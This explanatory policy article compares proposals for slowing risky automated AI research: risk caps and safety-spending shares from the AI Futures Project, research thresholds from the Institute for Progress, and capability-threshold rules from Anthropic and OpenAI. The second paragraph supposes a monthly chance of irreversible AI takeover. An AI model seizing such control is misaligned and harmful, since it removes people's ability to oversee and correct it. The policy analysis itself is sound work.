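The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism. It expects that a constant limit on capabilities research would mostly delay progress while AI is still relatively weak. The extra time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. It would therefore adjust the minimums based on government measurements of how capable the models are.

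The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum for each, such as an average 1 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover per month. With three companies at that limit, the risk adds up to about 40 percent in 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls the limit "enormously high", but in its example, going at full speed carries a 75 percent risk. It still sees advantages in fixed shares for safety, because they are easier to verify and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

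The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US innovation policy think tank, proposed a different rule in August 2026. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, or making further automation safer. The safety work could improve the models themselves or strengthen society's defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

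IFP sets no minimum share for safety. If a company moved everything to serving customers, the ratio of safety to capabilities would improve without any new safety research. The move could still reduce risk by giving existing safety researchers more time.

The argument for waiting is that the evidence is uncertain and slowing AI has drawbacks, such as delaying new medical treatments. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests suggest capabilities have been improving faster since its recent models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. People who disagree about whether automation will make AI dangerous could still agree on what should happen if it does.

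Waiting for a threshold could also leave too little time to act. IFP doesn't yet say where the thresholds should be, and asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. A company that had done little safety research before the threshold would have few experienced people to lead the new work. IFP recommends preparing now, for example by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capabilities.

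AI companies have made similar proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to set safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. Under such rules, a company that wanted to continue would have to spend whatever the safeguards cost, which might be 2 percent of its research budget for one model and 60 percent for the next.
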